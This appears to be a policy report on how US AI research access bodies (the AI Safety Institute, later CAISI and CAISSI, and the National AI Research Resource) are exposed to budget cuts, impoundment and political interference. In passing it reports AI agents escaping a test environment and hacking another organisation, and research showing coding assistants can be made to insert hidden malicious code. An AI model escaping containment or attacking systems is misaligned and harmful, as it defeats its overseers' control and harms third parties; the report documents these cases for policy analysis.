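# Protecting AI research access institutions from changes of government and budget cuts

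## What research access institutions do and how governments can weaken them

An AI research access institution is a public or semi-public body that obtains or shares access to AI models, computing power or data, so that people outside the companies that build AI can study it. The best-known examples, which date from 2023 and 2024, are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) and the National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that gives researchers computing time. All three depend mainly on public money and answer to governments that change every few years. Lawyers and budget officials have established ways to protect public bodies from such changes. "Insulation" here means any legal or financial arrangement that makes it harder for a new government or legislature to close a body, redirect it or cut its funding.

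### Why researchers need an intermediary

The most capable AI models are mostly closed. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour) on its own machines, and outsiders send in questions and read the answers. A researcher can learn a good deal through an ordinary account, but safety filters can hide what the model is able to do.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its internal activations and the ability to retrain it. Evaluators with less access are more likely to miss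 a dangerous capability. In practice, evaluators mostly get black-box access and have days rather than weeks to use it. For example, the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Companies often allow outside assessments that no law requires, so much of this access depends on their goodwill.

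Developers have reasons for caution. An outsider with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one with a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards common in other industries can handle most of these risks: non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, activity logs, screened personnel, and rooms where visitors read documents on site. But each safeguard takes up the developer's scarce staff time.

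No developer will go through all that for every university group that asks. Five developers and 200 research groups would need 1,000 separate agreements, but only 205 if each signed with a single intermediary. An intermediary can also help with computing power and sensitive data. A university group that wants to train a large model or study its inner workings may need more processors than its grant can buy, while a shared pool can serve many groups in turn. A hospital or chatbot company that holds private records would rather deal with one accountable body than with hundreds of applicants.

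An intermediary of this kind is slow to replace. When it closes, its agreements lose a party, its cleared staff take other jobs, and whoever inherits its secure systems has to get them approved again. A successor has to hire and vet staff, build systems and negotiate agreements, all without a record of keeping secrets. This would probably take years. So if a legislature cuts the budget for eighteen months, restoring the money may not restore the institution.

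### Testing bodies and brokers

Staff at the US and UK institutes test models themselves, and outside researchers see what the institutes choose to publish. The National AI Research Resource passes computing time, data and models on to researchers elsewhere, who pick their own questions. The term "broker" fits the National AI Research Resource much better than a government laboratory, because a broker arranges dealings between two other parties, though people sometimes use it for all of these bodies.

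If a testing body stops operating, the public loses its findings and developers lose an official examiner, but university research continues much as before. If a broker stops operating, projects stall at every university that relied on it. A broker's users might also lobby for its survival, while a testing body has few potential lobbyists outside its own staff.

### Abolition, redirection and dismissal

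A government can weaken either kind of body by abolishing it, changing its mission, dismissing its leaders, cutting its appropriation, withholding money already appropriated, or leaving its posts empty. The power of a president or minister to do these things alone varies greatly.

Whether a government can abolish an institution depends on how it was created. The US executive cannot lawfully end a body that Congress created by statute. The case law is thin, but the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) illustrates the rule with an episode from 1973. Richard Nixon wanted to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency whose grant programmes Congress had ordered to run until June 1975. He requested no money for it in his next budget, and the agency's head told grantees to start winding down. A federal court blocked the closure because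 a budget request is not a law and the head had no authority to terminate the office without new legislation.

Many offices inside US departments have no such statute. A department head created them under general management powers and can close them under the same powers. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* makes a similar distinction for presidents, who may abolish an office they established but may not reorganise the executive branch against an act of Congress. Presidents could once reorganise faster by submitting plans to Congress, and they sent more than 100 between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. That power lapsed in 1984, and no president has had it since.

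Changing an institution's mission is easier than abolishing it, because the executive sets priorities and decides how to use optional powers. The executive has a lot of discretion if the law provides that an office "may" support AI research, but little if the office "shall" give outside researchers access to computing. If Congress gave the duty to the head of the department rather than to the office, the head can usually reassign it. A rule against abolition does not apply to these changes because the staff, budget line and legal identity all continue. This is roughly how the US AI Safety Institute was able to change its name and emphasis without closing.

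The executive also largely controls the dismissal of leaders. The head of an office that a department created serves under the department's secretary. Congress tried to protect members of some boards by allowing their dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

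### The path of the money

Take an invented broker programme that gives university researchers computing time, costs $20 million a year and is now in its second year.

The budget process begins each year when the president sends Congress a request, which in this example includes no money for the programme. Congress does not have to follow the request. For fiscal year 2026, the president proposed cutting scientific research funding by 22 per cent, but Congress refused and held non-defence research spending roughly level, according to the Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026).

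The programme already has an authorization, a law that created it and set a ceiling of $20 million a year. An authorization of this kind provides no money. (Some authorizing laws do provide it, permanently and outside the yearly round, as Legislative Procedure's *Budgeting in Practice* (2018) notes; that is mandatory spending.)

A programme gets its money through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency make commitments the Treasury must then pay. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress often hasn't passed full-year appropriations by then. It instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap appropriation that usually keeps programmes going at about last year's rate. Suppose a programme receives $20 million a year and the stopgap lasts 73 days, a fifth of the year. The programme gets $4 million for that period, and its manager cannot safely sign a year-long contract until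 mid-December, when Congress passes a full-year act providing the whole $20 million. A programme in its first year would probably get nothing during the stopgap, because continuing resolutions customarily bar new activities.

Only Congress can cut an appropriation, but it can end a programme that depends on annual funding by not passing a new appropriation. Abolishing a statutory body, by contrast, requires both chambers to pass legislation.

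Next, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, releases the money to the agency in instalments, for example $5 million a quarter. This step, called apportionment, exists to stop agencies from running out of money early, but OMB can also use it to slow funding. *Science* reported in March 2026 that OMB was doing this to the National Science Foundation (excerpted in fedbudgetguy, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*).

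Spending then happens in two stages. The agency first obligates the money by signing contracts and awarding grants, and the Treasury pays the bills later, sometimes years later. By late August the agency has obligated $12 million for the programme. The other $8 million expires on 30 September unless the agency obligates it first.

### Withholding and the Impoundment Control Act

Those last $8 million are the easiest target. Withholding, or impoundment, is the executive's delay of money that Congress has appropriated, or its refusal to spend it. Presidents had done this in small ways since Jefferson, who left $50,000 for gunboats unspent in 1803 because the need had passed. Nixon went further and withheld money from programmes because he opposed them. Congress answered with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, whose workings the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act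 of 1974* (2025) and GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* both set out. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's audit agency.)

Under the Act, a president who wants to withhold money must send Congress a special message either deferring the money or proposing its rescission. A deferral delays spending, but not past the end of the fiscal year. It is lawful only to provide for contingencies, to capture savings, or where another law allows it. Disagreement with the programme is not a permitted ground. A rescission is a law that cancels money already appropriated, and the president may propose one because of policy disagreement. The president may withhold the money for 45 days, not counting longer adjournments, while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress has not passed a rescission bill by then, the president must release the money to the agency and may not propose rescinding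 the same funds again.

How much the invented programme loses depends almost entirely on the date of the message. If the message came on 1 March, the programme would lose a couple of months. A message on 28 August starts a 45-day clock that runs into October, and by then the $8 million has expired. Both critics and supporters call this a pocket rescission. In a November 2018 letter to GAO, OMB argued that the Act sets no limit on how late in the year a message may come. GAO concluded the following month that the Act does not allow pocket rescissions, because the president alone cannot shorten the life of an appropriation. The Trump administration has used pocket rescissions in two successive years. In September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, it moved to cancel $810 million (Schneid, 2026, *What Is a 'Pocket Rescission'?*).

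GAO's reading looks stronger. On OMB's view, a president could cancel any unobligated one-year money by waiting until August, so the 45-day limit would protect very little. No court has ruled for the administration on the merits, according to *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, an October 2026 analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the practice. But getting a court to rule in time is difficult. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid while the case continued, and showed some sympathy for the argument that private groups cannot sue over the Act. If they cannot, that would leave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and has a statutory power to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that this power has never been firmly tested, because the only suit, in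 1975, ended when the agency concerned resumed using the funds. GAO has not sued the Trump administration so far. In October 2026 Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, attributed this to GAO having only an acting head, in remarks reproduced by fedbudgetguy. Lower courts can still help in particular cases, as when a federal judge that autumn delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support.

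So the executive needs Congress to cancel money for good, and in practice has sometimes managed without.

The Impoundment Control Act limits Senate debate on a rescission bill to ten hours, so opponents cannot block it by filibuster. Ordinary appropriations usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a narrow majority can cancel spending that both parties agreed to. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) records that in July 2025 Congress passed the first such law since 1992, after the president asked it to cancel $9.4 billion. The Act also protects some spending. Where a law directs money to particular recipients and gives officials no choice, as with a grant formula, the president may not withhold it even for the 45 days. A broker's money could in principle have that protection, but a grant competition would not easily fit, because officials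 choose the winners.

### Empty posts

The executive can leave posts empty without anyone's approval. The Vacancies Act of 1998 does not require a president to nominate anyone, but it limits who may temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation, and for how long. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, the limit is normally 210 days, or 300 around the inauguration of a new president, with more time while a nomination is pending. After that the post stays vacant, and what an unauthorised stand-in does in it has no legal force. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that some courts apply the limits only to duties that the absent officer alone may perform, and that most duties can be delegated. Other courts have rejected delegations of the whole job. The Act does not apply to posts that don't need Senate confirmation, which may include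 the head of an access institution deep inside a department.

Vacancies lower down can do as much damage, and budget law offers little remedy. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2020) examined unfilled jobs at the National Weather Service and found no unlawful withholding, because the agency was committing its money at a steady pace. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent layoff notices to most of the staff of three oversight offices, and GAO again found no violation. Government Executive (2025) reported that the decision followed an old precedent that layoffs do not automatically count as impoundment. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) did find a violation, at a small agency that had cut back its functions and withheld grants and other funds. Withheld grant money seems easier to challenge than unfilled jobs or layoffs. If that is right, the 1974 Act protects a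 broker, which mostly passes resources on, somewhat better than a testing body, whose main asset is its staff.

### Protective arrangements and their common limit

Each of the following arrangements makes some of these moves harder.

| Arrangement | What it is | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | An act of the legislature sets the body's existence and duties | Abolition by the executive alone; mission change, if the duties are precise |
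| Multi-year appropriation | Money that an agency may commit over more than one fiscal year | Late-year withholding, until the final year |
| Advance appropriation | Money enacted one or more years before the fiscal year in which it becomes available | Sudden cuts |
| Mandatory appropriation | Money from a standing law, which flows without a yearly vote until that law expires or changes | Cuts through inaction |
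| Trust fund | A US government account for money that a law earmarks for a stated purpose; it need not hold invested capital | Diversion to other uses |
| Endowment | Invested capital that an institution owns, whose returns pay for its work | Cuts and withholding |
| Fixed term | A set length of office, which does not by itself bar earlier dismissal | Routine replacement of a whole board after an election |
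| For-cause protection | A rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct | Dismissal over policy |

Some of these conflict with each other. If the invented programme had its $20 million for three years instead of one, the August message would do less harm, because the $8 million would still be available in October. But a legislature looking for savings could also find the unspent money, and a rescission bill could cancel it over a longer period.

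These protections are all limited because one legislature cannot bind the next. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, along with any protections written into it. The US Supreme Court has described Congress as having "plenary control" over even the existence of executive offices. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* describes permanent tax and spending law as permanent "unless and until changed, which it often is". An endowment that belongs to a body outside government comes closest to an exception, because repealing the law that funded it does not by itself bring the money back. A legislature can still tax the endowment or attach new conditions to it.

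Insulation can shift the need to act from an institution's supporters to its opponents. Supporters must win a vote every year to renew annual funding, whereas a standing law stays in force until opponents win a vote to repeal it. In the United States, repeal requires both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. The same law offers less protection in Britain or Canada, where the government usually controls the lower house and can repeal most of what its predecessor passed. There, it mainly delays repeal and prompts a public debate.

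## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute started with almost no protection from changes of government or budget cuts. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order gave a series of AI tasks to the commerce secretary and NIST, and the department created the institute to carry them out, though journalists often credit the order itself with creating it, as in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No act of Congress required the institute to exist, listed its duties or gave its director a term.

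NIST itself was better protected because Congress established it by statute and, since 2020, has also required it to work on AI measurement and standards. The EA Crux Project, an online wiki, attributes the choice of NIST to house the institute to its technical credibility, its record of writing standards in fields such as cybersecurity, and its non-partisan reputation. But NIST is not a regulator, and companies may ignore its guidance, so the institute could examine an unreleased commercial model only if the developer agreed.

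### Access by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Developers had some reason to want a government tester. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has pointed out that hardly anyone outside government can check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Later that year, the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

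In November 2024 the institute also began chairing an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to jointly develop tests for dangers such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. This gave the institute allies elsewhere in government and access to expertise it could not have afforded to hire.

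Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. The institute stayed open because NIST did not need the order to test AI systems. The commerce secretary could have closed it at any time without asking Congress, but he changed its name and mission instead.

### The June 2025 conversion

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would use the department's expertise to understand fast-moving AI systems,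 find weaknesses in American and foreign ones, and strengthen US innovation while keeping the products secure. The department described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its headline. The statement includes the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The complaint about regulation does not fit the institute very well, since it had no power to regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a concern about voluntary guidance from a government laboratory, which can become a requirement in practice over time if regulators, insurers or courts start to treat it as the measure of reasonable care. An administration that wanted fewer constraints on developers could sensibly worry about who writes that guidance.

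The table compares the duties in Lutnick's statement with the institute's earlier role. The column for the earlier role combines what the Commerce Department described in its founding announcement of November 2023 with work the institute took on in 2024.

| Subject | The institute, 2023–2024 | The centre, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
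| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Testing environments where they could study emerging risks and known harms | None | Dropped |
| Developers' models | Voluntary agreements; tests before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Kept, with a narrower focus |
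| Foreign models and competition | No separate duty | Comparison of US and rival systems; study of foreign systems' adoption, hidden backdoors and covert influence | Added |
| Other US agencies | Chair of the TRAINS taskforce | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | Kept |
| Other countries | Cooperation through an international network of AI safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards | Replaced |

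For independent research, the most important loss is the plan for testing environments, which would have made the institute partly a broker. Under Lutnick's list, the centre only does testing, and its main client is industry. The department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The mention of agreements with outside evaluators allows some collaboration but doesn't require it. The institute was barely a year old in January 2025 and had probably not got far with the plan, so researchers mainly lost a planned service.

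The phrase "demonstrable risks" also seems chosen to narrow the centre's mission. In mid-2025 it would have covered a model that helps someone attack a computer network, but perhaps not a model that escapes its developer's control, which many officials considered speculative. A year later the distinction mattered much less. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation. The centre has since published advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which shows that a broadly worded mission can expand again without being rewritten.

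The centre continued its testing. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee a week after the announcement that the centre would stay inside the agency. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported shortcomings and security risks. It published another, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Both evaluations fit the centre's new duty to assess foreign systems.

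### Three directors between April and July 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but Burns was gone within days. Axios reported that officials had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which was that Burns was still going through onboarding when it picked somebody else. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The director had no fixed term and no for-cause protection, so the department could replace Burns without having to give a reason.

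The replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, as MeriTalk noted. Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, also became acting head of the centre. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. It had not named one by early November.

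The vacancy matters more than it might at a larger agency. Raman has the whole of NIST to run, and the centre needs someone who can argue its case in the White House, attract scarce technical staff and persuade companies to keep sharing their models. The centre also appears to have lost one of its best-known experts, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI. Transformer described him in July as the centre's head of AI safety, but by August CNN was calling him a former adviser to it.

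### More agreements, less publicity

While its leadership was changing, the centre gained access to more models through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part through TRAINS.

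The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, but NIST said the parties had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". It is not clear what the companies conceded or gained. The body began with two developers and had agreements with five by mid-2026, even though the president had revoked the order behind its creation.

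One reason is that the administration had changed its mind about testing. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released publicly. Officials then considered reviewing models before release, and Fortune (2026) described them as embracing policies they had once rejected. The new interest in testing also created competition for the work. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to industry.

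The centre's announcement was online for only a few days. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, by CNN's Gold, reports that the White House had it removed because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. Officials then told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. A joint assessment with the UK institute that month also compared a Chinese model with closed American ones. The testers had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally requires the developer's help. That help could have come through the UK institute, so the assessment is only suggestive evidence that the US agreements were still in force.

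The status of TRAINS is less certain. NIST wrote in early May that participants now came from more than 10 agencies, but this was before the instruction about interagency meetings. If officials enforced that instruction strictly, the taskforce may have kept its members but seldom met.

### The halt in published evaluations

On 2 June Trump signed the order. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center doubted that CISA was ready, because the agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

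A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report as saying that the centre was to pause its public reports while the administration put the new order into effect. There is a serious argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks can help attackers, and the NSA knows far more than NIST about such attacks. That argument justifies removing dangerous details from a report, but it does not obviously justify withholding a model's overall scores.

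The first objection on record from Congress came from Ted Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican party. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its findings. He based his case on competition rather than safety, arguing that open findings help American researchers and testing companies, and that the DeepSeek reports had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

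On 3 August, U.S. Senate Democrats wrote to senior officials to ask how the administration assesses and restricts AI models. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the pages about the agreements, and the blocked reports. He asked for answers by 1 September. He also noted that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's Action Plan had directed it to research this and publish "as appropriate". That wording let officials decide what to publish, and the plan was a policy document that the administration could stop following at any time.

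The halt was never total, however. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. NIST's website also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, which a Chinese developer released in mid-August, and a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre still publishes general guidance and work on Chinese models' cyber abilities, but full reports on American models and findings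 on Chinese propaganda seem to be missing.

The gap is still serious for outside researchers. They can often download a Chinese model and test it themselves, but they cannot do that with an unreleased American one, which is where a government body's access is hardest to replace. Companies' own documents have not filled the gap. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and its public version, Fable, listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none from the American centre. The centre may have found nothing new, or it may have told the companies privately, but the public cannot tell which.

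The administration has been equally reluctant to explain its own testing rules. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

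### The second renaming and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on NIST's website shows a modification date of 30 September. Around the same time, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change seems to be one of vocabulary, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

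The more consequential change was in who gives the centre its instructions. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under four officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, which overlaps with the centre's role as industry's main point of contact. Nobody has publicly explained how the two fit together. Ferguson's commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped AI agents. If companies suspect that what they show the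 centre's testers could reach an investigator, they may share less.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and it did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

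Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, because people who work close to the president get noticed.

The hopeful reading has some merit, because the centre's distance from power has reduced its influence. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable temporarily. The centre seems to have tested the model only days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But according to Transformer, a handful of presidential advisers and cabinet members made the decision with little regard to the tests. If the centre had reported to the White House, it might at least have been present when they decided.

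But the events of 2026 support the critics. According to the available accounts, White House officials removed a director, had an announcement deleted and stopped the centre's reports, all before any reporting arrangement existed. Closer contact would make such interventions easier. The informality of this contact is also a problem, because there is no order for Congress to examine or decision for a court to review, while NIST remains formally responsible for work that others may be directing. The centre might get more money, but the White House can only request it, and Congress would have to appropriate it.

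### The budget

The centre has never had much money. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024, its first year with money of its own, and up to $10 million again in fiscal 2026. The Associated Press put the $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. Transformer put the UK budget at "almost six times" the American one, which it counted as about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computer systems. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

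When the loan runs out, the centre's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress provides more, even though its agreements now cover five developers instead of two and it has new duties on foreign models. Gold reported a staff of roughly 30, about a third of the British number. No one has cut the centre's appropriation since 2024, but inflation and a larger workload have had some of the effect of a cut.

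### What a statute would have changed

Bills before Congress would establish the centre in law, and supporters hope this would protect it from political interference. The history since 2023 suggests a more limited benefit. A statute that only established the centre would mainly stop the executive from abolishing it alone, and nobody has abolished it. The centre remains inside NIST, with part of its staff, its agreements and at least the formal structure of its taskforce. The administration found a use for it and so had little reason to close it. Without a statute, a future commerce secretary who disagreed could close it with a memo.

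A statute could have preserved more of the mission if Congress had written the duties precisely. If a law had required NIST to provide testing environments to outside researchers, Lutnick could not lawfully have dropped that duty from the list in June 2025, although he could have understaffed it. A general instruction to "advance the science of AI safety" would have achieved very little, because the centre's officials could have complied with it by testing only for cyber and biological risks.

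Precise wording would have helped most with the halt in publication. Congress could have required the centre to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within, say, 90 days, leaving out classified material and trade secrets. White House officials could not then have lawfully paused publication with a phone call. They could still have classified more of the results, especially after the NSA became involved, so the exceptions would have needed limits too. Enforcement would also have been uncertain, because a researcher who only wants to read a report may struggle to show a court the injury needed to sue. Even so, if officials had stopped publication anyway, Budd and Khanna could have cited a breach of the law instead of asking for a favour.

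A statute would have done less for the directors. Congress could have set a fixed term and required technical qualifications, but a fixed term alone does not prevent dismissal, and the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 makes for-cause protection doubtful. If the post had required Senate confirmation, the Vacancies Act would have applied, which usually limits an acting official to 210 days. Raman could then serve until mid-February 2027, counting from Fall's resignation on 20 July 2026, or longer if the president sent the Senate a nominee. Requiring confirmation might also have left the centre without a director for much of 2025 and 2026, since confirmations are slow.

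A statute naming the institute would have preserved its old name in law, but perhaps not in use. In September 2025, Trump authorised the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.

A statute of this kind would not have raised the budget, because an authorization provides no money. It also would not have secured the agreements, because developers share their models voluntarily and could still refuse unless Congress made access compulsory. A law could give NIST's director the final say over what the centre publishes, but it would do little to stop White House staff from contacting the testers directly.

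## National Science Foundation budgets and the National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research at US universities, runs the country's main public broker for AI. NSF has much better legal protection than the AI Safety Institute had, because Congress created it by statute in 1950 and gives it its own appropriations. In January 2026 Congress refused a request to cut NSF's budget by more than half, but the agency still committed 23 per cent less research money in fiscal 2026 than the year before.

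### Computing time and access to models

In January 2024 NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), as President Biden's executive order on AI had directed. Researchers, teachers and small companies can use it to get computing time, datasets, models and software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners. The private contributors include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Like the AI Safety Institute, the pilot stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order, because NSF could support it under its general powers.

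The pilot had helped more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by its second anniversary. By September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. NSF highlighted five projects at the second anniversary. Two use AI, one to identify crop pests and one to plan radiotherapy, and the other three study AI itself. For one of these three, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot's computers to test AI coding assistants and found that an attacker could make them insert malicious code while their output still looked normal.

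NSF planned to end the pilot in January 2026 but has kept it running while it builds a permanent version. On 1 September it announced an operations centre to run that version, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the award as $35 million over five years. The two institutions will build a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate resource providers, and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

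The award comes to $7 million a year. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the competition's rules, says the award covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, so the computing hardware has to come from other NSF programmes, other agencies and private partners. This spreads the risk of a budget cut, but the private partners' contributions are voluntary, and some of those partners sell the AI systems that independent researchers might want to criticise.

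The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University in Boston, is smaller and closer to the needs of AI safety research. It gives researchers white-box access to large open models, whose weights the developers have published. Anyone can download these models, but the biggest need more hardware than most university groups own. NDIF keeps the models running on a shared cluster at the University of Illinois. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of a model's internal calculations to record or change, sends it to NDIF and gets the results back. Many researchers can use the same copy at once, which is much cheaper than giving each of them a cluster.

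NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as its largest model and more than 100 universities and laboratories as users. Access is now free for research. NDIF does not help with closed models such as Claude or GPT, whose internals only their developers can examine.

NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024, but it did not commit the whole sum at once. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of federal award data, shows $1.6 million committed in May 2024 and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. The project runs until April 2028. The remaining $2.8 million presumably depended on later appropriations and on NSF's willingness to keep funding the project.

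### Two requests for a cut of more than half

The president asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, this was 56.9 per cent below the previous year's $9.1 billion and would have cut the main research account by 58.4 per cent. In the same request, NSF said it would continue to support the NAIRR pilot because AI was an administration priority.

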